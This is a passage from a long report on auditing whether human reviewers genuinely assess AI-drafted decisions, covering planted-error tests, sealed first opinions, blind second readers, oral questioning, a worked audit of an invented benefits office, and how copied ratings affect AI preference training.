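Estimating the catch rate precisely takes many more planted errors. If referees catch 45 of 50, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The referees might miss as few as one error in 30, or more than one in five, so the office couldn't honestly advertise a catch rate of "at least 90%".

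Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a referee misses 5% of errors, the probability of catching all *n* planted errors is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.8% for 59. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 5% therefore needs at least 59 planted errors with none missed. The table lists the number needed for other claims and how many more are needed if the referee misses one.

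| Claim, with 95% confidence | Errors needed if none missed | Errors needed if one missed |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate under 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor should decide in advance how many errors to plant. If the office keeps planting errors until the score looks good, these calculations no longer hold.

A low planting rate makes the test slow. With one planted error per 50 drafts, a referee has to review 2,950 drafts to meet 59 errors, which takes about 197 working days at 15 rulings a day. Ten referees together would need about 20 days, but their combined score can hide a weak referee. If nine of them catch every error and the tenth catches half, the office's catch rate is still 95%.

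Small samples are also a poor basis for discipline. A referee who catches 90% of errors on average will catch seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time. If the pass mark is eight, an office with 100 such referees should expect to fail about seven of them by chance. The EU retrains and retests screeners who fail, which does less harm to those who were unlucky than dismissing them would.

### Errors that are too easy or too familiar

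The intervals measure only the effect of chance, not whether the planted errors resemble the ones that matter. Experience at airports suggests that this resemblance is hard to achieve.

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images with loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

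Unrealistic images should be easier to catch, so the 88% hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. If they caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected images also do better on a certification test. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, so a catch rate means little without a description of the test that produced it.

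Planted errors in text can be just as artificial. A ruling on unemployment benefits that cites a law on fishing licences tests only whether the referee is paying any attention. If every planted error is a wrong section number, referees will learn to check section numbers and will warn each other. An inserted sentence may also sound different from the rest of the draft. To create a draft that overlooks a document, the agency could rerun its tool without that document, so that the altered draft reads as smoothly as one with a genuine mistake.

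Airports can avoid some unrealistic images by showing a stored picture of a complete bag, but only where the screener can't see the real one. A similar substitution wouldn't work on a Nevada referee, who would immediately recognise a draft from someone else's hearing. An asylum official who works from a summary of a colleague's interview might not notice the substitution, so an asylum office could test its staff with closed cases.

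The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. If referees catch 95% of wrong statutes but only 40% of missing documents, a test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 67.5%. But if four in five of the tool's real errors are missing documents and the rest are wrong statutes, the true rate is 51%. An auditor who reports the two rates separately can recalculate the overall rate whenever the tool's mix of errors changes.

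### When a test goes wrong

In January 2010, Slovak police hid explosives in an unsuspecting passenger's luggage to train sniffer dogs. According to the Slovak account in HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane*, the dog found one of two packages, but the officer in charge was busy and failed to remove the other. About 3 ounces of plastic explosive flew to Dublin, where police later detained the passenger for several hours. "It never should be done to someone unwittingly," said Clark Kent Ervin, a former inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security. Six years earlier, French police had lost a suitcase containing nearly 5 ounces of explosives in a similar exercise.

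Threat image projection avoids this danger because the bomb exists only on the screen, and Anthropic's study had the same advantage. An office should likewise put the error in a copy that its system can't issue. Otherwise, somebody has to remember to retrieve the signed refusal before it reaches the worker.

A test image can cause trouble if nobody can tell that it was a test. After the attacks of September 2001, the US authorities switched off threat image projection because they feared that screeners would mistake its test images for real threats, causing delays and panic. In Atlanta, the software failed to display "This is a test", so when a screener correctly reported a suspicious device, her colleagues searched for a bomb that didn't exist (Schneier, 2006, *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*). The airport's checkpoints closed for two hours and at least 120 flights were affected,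 according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*. An office should therefore keep a separate list of its planted errors, which a supervisor can check if the software fails.

A planted error can also affect the real decision. After acting on the altered draft, the referee still has to review the correct one, and the false version may have biased the referee's view of the case. Passing the case to a colleague would avoid that bias, but the colleague didn't hold the hearing. The agency could limit the risk by planting errors only in non-urgent cases with enough time for a second review.

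Consent is easier to get from referees than from the people whose cases they decide. An office can tell its referees that it will test them, what it will do with the scores and how they can challenge a result, without revealing when or where the errors will appear. Anthropic's testers had agreed to an evaluation in much the same way. The warehouse worker has not agreed to a test, which could delay the money he is waiting for. The agency could at least be honest by announcing publicly that it tests referees on live cases and limits any delay, but an office that can use closed cases has little reason to involve him.

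### A good score and one signed ruling

Planting errors tests independent judgment directly because it gives reviewers wrong drafts that they should reject. If Nevada's referees caught 56 of 59 realistic errors during ordinary work, that result would support the agency's claim of human review much better than any approval rate or training certificate could. The worker could also learn something about his own refusal from the score, since referees who catch most errors sign few wrong rulings.

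A referee's record of catching planted errors wouldn't show that the referee judged a particular case. The ruling in that case may have been the last of 60 that day, and Anthropic's figures suggest how much attention can vary within a single session. The ruling may also date from before the tests began, when referees had no reason to expect planted errors.

The office's average is even less informative once the worker proves that his refusal was wrong. In the office with ten referees and a 95% catch rate, nine of them catch every error of the kind tested. If his draft contained such an error and a referee signed it, that referee must have been the tenth.

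## Securing a human judgment before the draft is seen

An office can get evidence about the ruling in the warehouse worker's own case, which planted errors don't provide, by changing the order of the work. Nevada's referee hears the worker before the tool writes anything, so an opinion the referee records at the end of the hearing can't have come from the draft. The office can also have a colleague decide the case without the draft, or question the referee about the ruling.

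### A sealed first opinion

The tool takes about five minutes to write a ruling, which is long enough for the referee to record a view. The referee could enter a provisional result, the main reason in a sentence or two, and how confident they are. The system would timestamp and lock the entry before displaying the draft. A referee who later signed a different result, or the same result for a different reason, would have to explain the change and cite the evidence for it.

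Suppose the entry in the worker's case was "Not eligible. He told two colleagues he was quitting before the supervisor spoke to him." The referee had a result and a reason that came from the hearing. The entry wouldn't show that the referee checked the draft, which might still cite the wrong statute. If the entry was "eligible" and the referee signed a refusal, the referee's explanation for the change becomes the main evidence. An auditor can check "I had overlooked his resignation email", but "the draft was more thorough" is close to an admission that the referee deferred to the draft.

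Confidence matters because people give up weakly held opinions more easily, and often should. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. Participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. If a referee drops a firm view without citing any new fact, the auditor has a reason to open the file.

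### Experiments on deciding first

Making people commit to an answer before they see a machine's is a form of cognitive forcing. The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and other ways of interrupting quick, intuitive decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. One forcing design required an answer before the suggestion appeared, another imposed a 30-second wait, and another showed the suggestion only on request.

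When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with an ordinary AI explanation, 27% with a forcing design and 49% with no AI at all. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all questions, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%), probably because people also made less use of the AI's correct suggestions. The 27% figure combines all the forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show how much deciding first helps by itself.

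*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the timing of an AI's assessment affects radiologists' judgments. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its assessment with the image reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had decided first.

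The AI's influence was partly useful. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to agree most, radiologists who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Taken at face value, deciding first would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. These small differences could be due to chance, but we would expect this trade-off from any procedure that makes people rely less on advice.

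A first opinion can also be hard to give up. The radiologists who had decided first changed only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate overall.

Later trials had mixed results. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief arousals in sleep recordings. AI help improved their counts much more when they received it afterwards, as a quality check, than when they had it from the start. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such benefit among 70 American physicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians who decided first scored 82%, and those who could consult the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians who started with the AI scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final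 diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most.

One likely cause is that the AI diagnosed more accurately than the physicians. Another is that physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, a mistake any office could repeat. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% of cases where it hadn't seen a physician's answer. A referee's first opinion must therefore be hidden from the tool as well, or a draft that seems to confirm that opinion may only be repeating it.

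Requiring people to write something doesn't guarantee they will think harder. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbot recommendations on 150 people. A simple warning reduced the share of these recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the experiment detected no benefit, though with 30 people in each group it could have missed a modest one. *AI Watchdog* also cites work by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to AI in decisions, mentions research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

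Deciding first also doesn't seem to train people to judge better on their own. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), American adults practised checking health claims with an AI that showed either its answer or the evidence first. About eight days later they judged new claims without its answers, and those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first. The AI had always been right during practice, so nobody had learned what its mistakes looked like.

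### What the record is worth anyway

These trials mostly tested whether deciding first leads to better decisions. Even when accuracy stays the same, deciding first can help an auditor, who can compare the first answer with the final one. Everett and colleagues had both, so they could see that physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after consulting the AI and fell in 12. An office that kept only final answers would have no record of cases like those 12, where a professional had a better answer and abandoned it.

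Deciding first adds only modest time if the reviewer already knows the case. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both arrangements. Everett's physicians took 723 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when they didn't. Those figures exclude six of the 43 participants, who sometimes skipped required steps, such as pasting in their own answers, even with a researcher running the session. Software should therefore withhold the draft until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. The extra time is much greater for an asylum official who works from a summary, because forming an honest first opinion requires reading the transcript.

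Reviewers may resent the procedure. Buçinca said in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that participants disliked the forcing designs. In her data they rated those designs as more complex, but the difference in how much they wanted to use them was small and not statistically significant. The sleep specialists preferred having AI from the start, though they did better when it came later. Everett's physicians were happy either way, and about 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, but they had volunteered for a study of AI.

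A sealed opinion is a formality if the referee can enter it without thinking. If 80% of appeals fail, a referee who types "not eligible" after every hearing will match the right result in about 80% of cases. Requiring the written reason to mention a fact from the hearing gives some protection. But a referee could still paste the transcript into a private chatbot and copy its answer into the box. The entry would have a specific reason and a genuine time stamp from before the official draft, but the judgment would be the chatbot's. Because different AI models often reach the same conclusion, the entry would also look like independent support for the draft. Asking for the entry in the hearing room, before a transcript exists, would make this much harder.

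### A blind second reader

In a blind second reading, a colleague decides the case again without knowing the first result. Nevada's software could pick 5% of signed rulings at random and send another referee the transcript, the documents and the law, but not the draft or the ruling. The colleague would record a result and a main reason, and a third person would compare them with what the first referee signed. Nobody should know at the time of signing which rulings the software will pick.

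Breast screening has used second readers for years. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first radiologist called 2,928 women back for more tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second, who didn't know those decisions, called back another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. So the first reader found 88% of the cancers the pair found. Each additional cancer took about 1,200 second readings and six or seven false alarms.

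Those figures show the value of a second reader, but they don't show whether that reader should be blind to the first decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared the two arrangements. Second readers recalled 4.73% of women when they couldn't see the first decision and 5.18% when they could. But the first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09% against 5.35%), and blinding can't have caused that because they made their decisions first. Something else must have differed between the two sets of screenings, so blinding accounts for perhaps 0.2 percentage points of the difference between second readers.

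An auditor can learn more from two referees' agreement if neither has read the draft. Referees who have read it may agree because it persuaded them both. Agreement between referees who haven't read it can't come from the draft, and it suggests that the evidence leads competent people to that result. They may still share a mistake, such as a misreading of the statute that they learned in the same training course.

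Some agreement is also luck. In an office where 80% of appeals fail, two referees who guessed at random in that proportion would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Referees who agreed in 84% of those appeals would have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. Fogliato and colleagues used a version of kappa for groups. It was 0.55 among radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start and 0.49 among those who decided before seeing it, so the shared advice probably accounted for some of the agreement. Kappa was only 0.44 among experts who had earlier labelled the same X-rays independently, partly because the researchers had chosen images on which those experts disagreed. A referee whose ruling differs from a blind colleague's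 may therefore not have been careless.

The most useful cases are the ones where the blind reader disagrees with the draft. For example, blind readers might disagree with 100 drafts, and a second group of blind readers, given the same cases, might disagree with 60 of them. If the referees who signed after seeing the drafts had rejected only ten of the 100, they accepted about 50 that an uninfluenced colleague would probably have rejected. The auditor would still have to find out who was right, because a good draft may have corrected a common human error, and because the signing referees had seen the witnesses while the blind readers had only a transcript.

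A blind reading takes nearly as long as deciding the case without AI. At about an hour each, checking 50 rulings out of 1,000 would take 50 hours, or an average of three minutes for every ruling the office issues. Offices may be tempted to save time by giving the second reader an AI summary of the transcript, but the summary could leave out the same document as the draft. If both referees secretly use chatbots, their agreement may show only that two AI models agree. The check is also useless if managers treat every disagreement as the second reader's mistake.

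### Asking the signer to explain

Universities have long used conversation to check whether students understand the texts submitted under their names. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes the viva voce at Oxford, where examiners question students about their work, and proposes an AI version. The AI would start by asking about a specific, non-trivial detail and then judge the depth, coherence and accuracy of the answer.

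A supervisor in Nevada could question a referee in the same way minutes after the referee signs, without warning and without letting the referee look at the ruling. The referee would have to explain why the worker lost, name the strongest fact in his favour and say what would have changed the result. Someone who had weighed the case might answer that the worker's boss told him to go home, and that a message asking about his next shift would have pointed to a dismissal. But if the draft discusses the boss's remark, a referee who read only the draft could repeat it. So at least one question should concern something in the case file that the draft leaves out.

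*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) sets out a protocol for examining students who write programs with AI. The examiner first removes the explanatory comments, because AI-generated code comes with fluent ones that a student could read aloud. One of the protocol's standard questions, "What did the AI decide that you didn't?", would also suit a referee. In the worker's case, the answer may be that the AI framed the dispute as a resignation.

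*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared questions meant to help people review AI plans, using 214 participants who used AI for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, although participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds may have been counterproductive. The experiment did not test whether the answers reveal a poor review, but its findings are a reason to ask a referee what the draft takes for granted as well as what would change the result.

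The best evidence that oral answers add information comes from students. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system examined 247 students in an operating systems course on programs they had submitted. Their oral scores had no detectable correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07), but a moderate one with their average grades (0.42). The examiner could therefore infer almost nothing from good code about whether its author could explain it. The correlation with grades is harder to interpret, because able students may also talk well about code they have barely read. A quick-witted referee could similarly give a plausible defence of a ruling they had not read.

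A person can also learn the reasons after signing. The *Tool-Invariant Framework* accepts this for students, because a student who drills with an AI until they can answer the questions has learned what the course was meant to teach. But this doesn't help the warehouse worker. If the referee signed on Tuesday and studied the file on Thursday for an interview on Friday, the understanding came too late to guide the decision. The questions have to come without notice and before the ruling goes out, when a bad answer can still stop it. A long delay is also unfair to the referee, because even a careful one may remember little about one case after six months and more than a thousand others.

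Teachers at a workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) objected most consistently that oral examinations don't scale. In an office, a ten-minute interview takes 20 minutes of staff time, so questioning referees on 50 rulings would take about 17 hours. AI examiners could reduce that time. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a New York University system that conducts a spoken examination, then has three language models grade the transcript, read one another's assessments and revise their own. An agency using it would rely on AI to certify that people had checked AI, and a referee at a home computer could get the answers from another chatbot, but having a supervisor in the same room avoids both problems.

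### Choosing between them

| Procedure | What a good result shows | Time cost | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first opinion | The reviewer had a result and a reason before seeing the draft | Up to about 90 seconds per case in the trials, but much more if the reviewer doesn't know the case | Reviewers enter the usual result every time or copy another AI's answer |
| Blind second reader | A person without the draft reached the same result from the evidence | Nearly a full decision for each sampled case | The reader knows the outcome, works from an AI summary or asks a chatbot |
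| Oral questioning | The signer can explain the case and the evidence against the result | About 20 minutes of staff time per interview | Reviewers get notice, rehearse stock answers or learn the reasons after signing |

Sealed opinions take so little work that an office can collect them in every case where the reviewer has already heard the evidence. The other procedures take more work and are practical mainly on samples, where they can expose sealed opinions that aren't genuine. A referee who wrote a detailed first opinion but can't discuss it ten minutes later probably got it from somewhere else. An office should also compare the accuracy of its rulings with and without sealed opinions, since Everett's results suggest that collecting them may sometimes improve the record but make decisions worse.

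The sealed opinion is also the only one of these records that would normally exist for the warehouse worker's own case. If he could obtain it on appeal, an entry of "eligible" followed by an unexplained refusal would help him far more than any statistic about the office. Referees would know that, and some would write first opinions too vague for any later ruling to contradict. The form should therefore require a definite result, and the agency should make clear that referees may change their minds if they give a reason.

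## A worked audit of one office

The office in this section and all its figures are invented. It decides housing benefit claims and states that its 15 caseworkers reviewed all 12,000 AI-drafted refusals it issued in 2025. In January 2026 an auditor comes to check that statement.

Before opening any records, the auditor and the office have to agree on what "reviewed" means. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines the similar claim that a person approves every external email an AI agent sends. Zhao specifies the policy, the period, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records and the decision rule, then classifies the claim as "contradicted", "supported" or "undecidable".

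The office's claim becomes: "Before signing each refusal in 2025, a caseworker assessed the draft well enough that they would probably have rejected it if it had cited the wrong rule or overlooked a document." A single refusal that nobody could have assessed contradicts this, but supporting it takes evidence about all 12,000 refusals. According to Zhao, approval records also can't establish what an approver understood. The 2025 records may therefore disprove the claim, but the auditor will have to test the caseworkers to find evidence for it.

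### The records from 2025

The auditor first secures the original drafts, because they may soon be deleted. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. An office that kept its drafts for only six months would already have deleted those from the first half of 2025. The Act's general logging duty won't even apply to uses such as benefits until 2 December 2027, according to Zhao.

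The American government auditing standards in GAO's *Requirements* rate originals above copies, and evidence from an unbiased third party above evidence from the management under audit. The auditor therefore gets the drafts from the AI vendor's server and a count of refusal letters from the company that mails them. If that company mailed 12,300 letters and the office's list has 12,000, the list is missing 300. A digital signature on the list wouldn't reveal the missing letters. In one of Zhao's examples, a signed log of three emails passes its integrity check even though the mail gateway recorded four.

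If the drafts are gone, the inquiry into 2025 could end here. In Californian food benefits, the notice sent to the claimant is often the only public justification for a decision, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). If an office kept only those notices, the auditor would mark the claim "undecidable" and record the lost drafts as a separate finding. But a letter posted before anyone signed it would immediately contradict the claim.

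All the drafts survive in this office, so the auditor compares them with the signed letters. The texts are identical in 9,300 cases (77.5%) and differ in 2,700. The auditor also asks for drafts that never became refusals, because cases where a caseworker rejected the draft and paid the claimant are some of the best evidence of judgment, and a list of refusals omits them. There are 245 of these, or 2% of all drafts. The claim about "each refusal" would fail if even one signed letter cited a rule that doesn't exist. If all 12,000 letters matched their drafts, the auditor would have to continue, since the drafts might all have been right.

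The auditor next checks the signing times. A typical draft contains about 300 words about the claimant, which take about 40 seconds to read at twice the ordinary speed. The auditor lists every letter that a caseworker signed within 40 seconds of opening the draft, then removes any that other records show had been read earlier. The 1,500 letters that remain are all unedited. They contradict the office's claim, so an auditor who only had to check the word "all" could stop here.

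But the other 10,500 claimants would still know nothing about their own refusals. The log lists a signer and a plausible time for each refusal, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a record can meet the literal requirements of a logging duty and still fail as evidence of oversight.

### The tests in 2026

ICO's *Human review*, the British data protection regulator's audit toolkit, recommends a form of planted error called "mystery shopping". Between February and November 2026, the benefits office plants 200 errors in draft copies that its system can't issue. Half cite a wrong rule and half overlook a document. The caseworkers catch 90 errors (45%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 52%). If they had caught none, the auditor could have stopped and reported that review in 2026 offered no protection against these errors. The auditor could have supported the claim for 2026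 if they had caught 195, but not for the 1,500 letters of 2025.

The last test withholds drafts at random. Public agencies have run similar experiments with algorithms that advise their staff. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report on an American child protection agency whose teams could consult a risk score in a random selection of 4,681 cases. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendations and found that seeing them did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate.

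In 2026 the office's tool again recommends refusal in 12,000 cases, and the system hides the draft from caseworkers in 1,000 of them. Caseworkers refuse 96% of the claims when they can't see the draft and 98% when they can. The drafts add about two refusals per 100 claims, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.2. Someone would have to decide those cases afresh to find out whether the extra refusals were right. If caseworkers had refused all 11,000 claims where they saw a draft, the auditor could have stopped there, because without the drafts they would have paid about 440 of those claimants.

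### From the catch rate to one refusal

To combine these results, the auditor treats every review as either engaged, meaning that the caseworker assessed the case, or disengaged. This is a simplification, but offices do contain both kinds. The ICO notes that a single hiring process may give some candidates meaningful human involvement and others none.

Suppose engaged reviewers catch 90% of planted errors and disengaged ones catch none. If *e* is the share of reviews that are engaged, the office's catch rate is 0.90*e*. It caught 45%, so *e* is 0.45 / 0.90, and half of the reviews are engaged. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the general formula, which in this case is

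*e* = (*C* − *d*) / (*a* − *d*)

where *C* is the office's catch rate, *a* is the rate for engaged reviews and *d* is the rate for disengaged ones.

The withheld drafts provide only a weak check on the disengaged share. If disengaged caseworkers sign every refusal and engaged ones decide as they would without the draft, an office split evenly between the two should refuse 98% of claims, halfway between 100% and the 96% refused without a draft. The observed rate matches, but the interval around the two-point gap would also fit a disengaged share of anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

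The edits can now help with individual letters. Suppose engaged reviews leave a draft unedited 60% of the time and disengaged ones 95% of the time. If half of the reviews in 2025 were also engaged, the 12,000 refusals divide like this:

| | Unedited | Edited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged review | 3,600 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Disengaged review | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |
| All refusals | 9,300 | 2,700 | 12,000 |

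Of the 9,300 unedited refusals, 3,600 had an engaged review, so the chance that any one of them did is 0.30 / 0.775, or about 39%. For an edited refusal, the chance is 0.20 / 0.225, or about 89%.

This is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. The auditor starts with the odds that a review was engaged, here 1 to 1, and multiplies them by the rate at which engaged reviews produce the evidence divided by the rate at which disengaged reviews do. For an unedited letter the multiplier is 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63, which gives odds of 0.63 to 1, a 39% probability that the review was engaged. For an edited letter it is 0.40 / 0.05, or 8, which gives odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

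Signing times improve the estimate. The 1,500 letters that caseworkers signed too quickly were all unedited, and none had an engaged review. Excluding them leaves 7,800 unedited refusals. Of these, 3,600 had an engaged review, which raises the chance of one to 46%.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the signing times.

| Change | Engaged share of reviews | Chance of engaged review if unedited | Chance of engaged review if edited | Share of letters that should be unedited |
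|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 39% | 89% | 77.5% |
| Engaged reviewers catch 60% of errors | 75% | 65% | 96% | 68.8% |
| Disengaged reviewers catch 20% | 36% | 26% | 82% | 82.5% |
| The office catches 30% | 33% | 24% | 80% | 83.3% |
| Engaged reviews leave 90% unedited | 50% | 49% | 67% | 92.5% |
| Disengaged reviews leave 70% unedited | 50% | 46% | 57% | 65.0% |

The auditor can compare the last column with the records, where 77.5% of letters were unedited. A row that predicts 92.5% can't be right unless another assumption is wrong. Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible rates and discarding the impossible ones. For example, if the office had caught 95% of planted errors, assuming that engaged reviewers catch 90% would imply that 106% of reviews were engaged, so the true catch rate would have to be higher than 90%.

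Many pairs of editing rates fit the records. If half of the reviews are engaged, any two rates that average 22.5% will do. As long as engaged caseworkers edit at least as often as disengaged ones, the chance that a review was engaged is between 35% and 50% for an unedited refusal and between 50% and 100% for an edited one. The range for edited refusals extends well below the auditor's 89% because disengaged caseworkers may make more cosmetic changes than the auditor assumed. The 39% for unedited refusals is therefore more reliable than the 89%, provided that half of the reviews are engaged.

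That half depends on the assumed 90%, which is the weakest part of the calculation. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts watched and scored teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had falsified. Although the experts had engaged with the videos, they caught only 44% of the planted errors, ranging from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest. If engaged caseworkers did no better, a catch rate of 45% would fit an office where every review was engaged.

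A missing payslip is a clearer error than a generous score for a video, so catching 90% of errors may be realistic in a benefits office, but the auditor should still measure the rate. A supervisor could have caseworkers explain a set of cases from the files, then give them drafts of those cases with planted errors and count how many they catch. The result might still overstate how many they catch in ordinary work, where nobody asks for an explanation.

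An office average can also hide large differences between caseworkers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Each caseworker receives about 13 of the 200 planted errors. Under the original assumptions, the probability that an unedited refusal had an engaged review is about 12% if its signer caught two of the 13, and 91% if its signer caught 11. Thirteen errors are too few for a precise estimate, but a difference that large would matter more to a claimant than the office's average.

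### Whether 2026 can speak for 2025

The calculation applies a catch rate from 2026 to letters from 2025, which is reasonable only if the people, the workload and the drafts were alike in both years, and often they aren't. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October 2026 that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture had described human oversight that way. If the benefits office lost five of its 15 caseworkers in early 2026, the rest would each handle 1,200 refusals a year instead of 800, and the test could make 2025 look worse than it was. If the caseworkers knew they were being tested, they may have read more carefully, which would make 2025 look better than it was.

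The auditor can compare staff lists, signing times and the share of unedited letters across the two years. If the unedited share jumped in June 2026, when the vendor installed a new model, only the tests before June are much use for judging 2025. Similar figures in both years would be reassuring but not conclusive.

### What the auditor can sign

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for such engagements, allows an auditor to state that a claim is correct after thorough work. After more limited work, the auditor may state only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that it is wrong. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Here the auditor can reject the claim about all 12,000 refusals but can't give a conclusion on most of the individual refusals.

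An honest finding about the office could read:

The office incorrectly states that caseworkers reviewed all 12,000 AI-drafted refusals it issued in 2025. Caseworkers signed 1,500 of them within 40 seconds of first opening the draft, which is too little time to read what it says about the claimant. For the other 10,500, the records do not show whether the caseworker assessed the draft. Between February and November 2026, caseworkers caught 90 of 200 planted errors (45%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 52%). If caseworkers catch 90% of such errors when they assess a draft and none when they do not, they assessed about half of the drafts in 2026. The auditor has not measured those two rates and has no equivalent test for 2025.

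Under GAO's standards, a finding should also cover cause and effect where the audit's purpose requires them. The auditor doesn't yet know why caseworkers signed so quickly and would need to interview them and examine their workload before blaming anyone. The auditor also won't know the effect until someone re-decides a sample of the 1,500 claims.

One of the other claimants, whom the office refused in May 2025, asks about her own case. Her caseworker had the draft open for three minutes and changed nothing. The auditor could sign this:

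The caseworker had the draft open long enough to read it and signed it without changes. The records do not show whether the caseworker assessed the claim, so the auditor reaches no conclusion about that.

The 46% belongs in the auditor's working papers, next to its assumptions. In the finding, it would look like a measurement of her case, and a tribunal might take it to mean that an engaged review was less likely than not. If engaged caseworkers catch 60% of planted errors instead of 90%, and disengaged ones still leave 95% of drafts unedited, the same records imply an 83% chance of an engaged review. The burden of proof determines which side loses because of this uncertainty.

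The office can help her more by giving the claim to a blind second reader. That would take perhaps an hour and give her a human judgment, even though nobody can establish whether she got one in May.

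## What this means for AI training that relies on human evaluators

If a benefits office can't tell whether a caseworker assessed a claim, it can have another caseworker decide it again. AI companies have the same doubt about raters, the people they pay to judge their models' answers, but they use the raters' judgments as training data. If a rater approves a wrong answer without reading it, the model may learn to give similar answers to everyone who uses it.

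People still do some of this work by hand. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Human judgments enter training mainly as preference ratings. Researchers have proposed AI critiques and debate to help people judge work that is too hard for them to evaluate alone.

### Preference ratings, critiques and debate

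In preference training, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The company uses many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the ones people prefer score higher. It then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The usual reward model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers. If 73% of raters choose answer A, the reward model learns to score it about one point above B. The result is the same whether those raters read both answers or asked a chatbot which was better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) criticises existing preference models for leaving out such human factors, and warns that a company can probably do little about bad ratings once it has received them.

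Preference training assumes that each choice follows from the rater's own reading. Raters who guess do limited harm, because their errors fall on both sides and extra ratings dilute them. Raters who copy the same AI all make the same errors. Suppose the AI gets a question wrong, raters working alone get it right with probability *h*, and a share *k* of all ratings are copies of the AI's answer. The share of correct ratings is then *h*(1 − *k*). If *h* is 75%, most ratings will repeat the AI's mistake once more than a third are copies, and collecting more ratings will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

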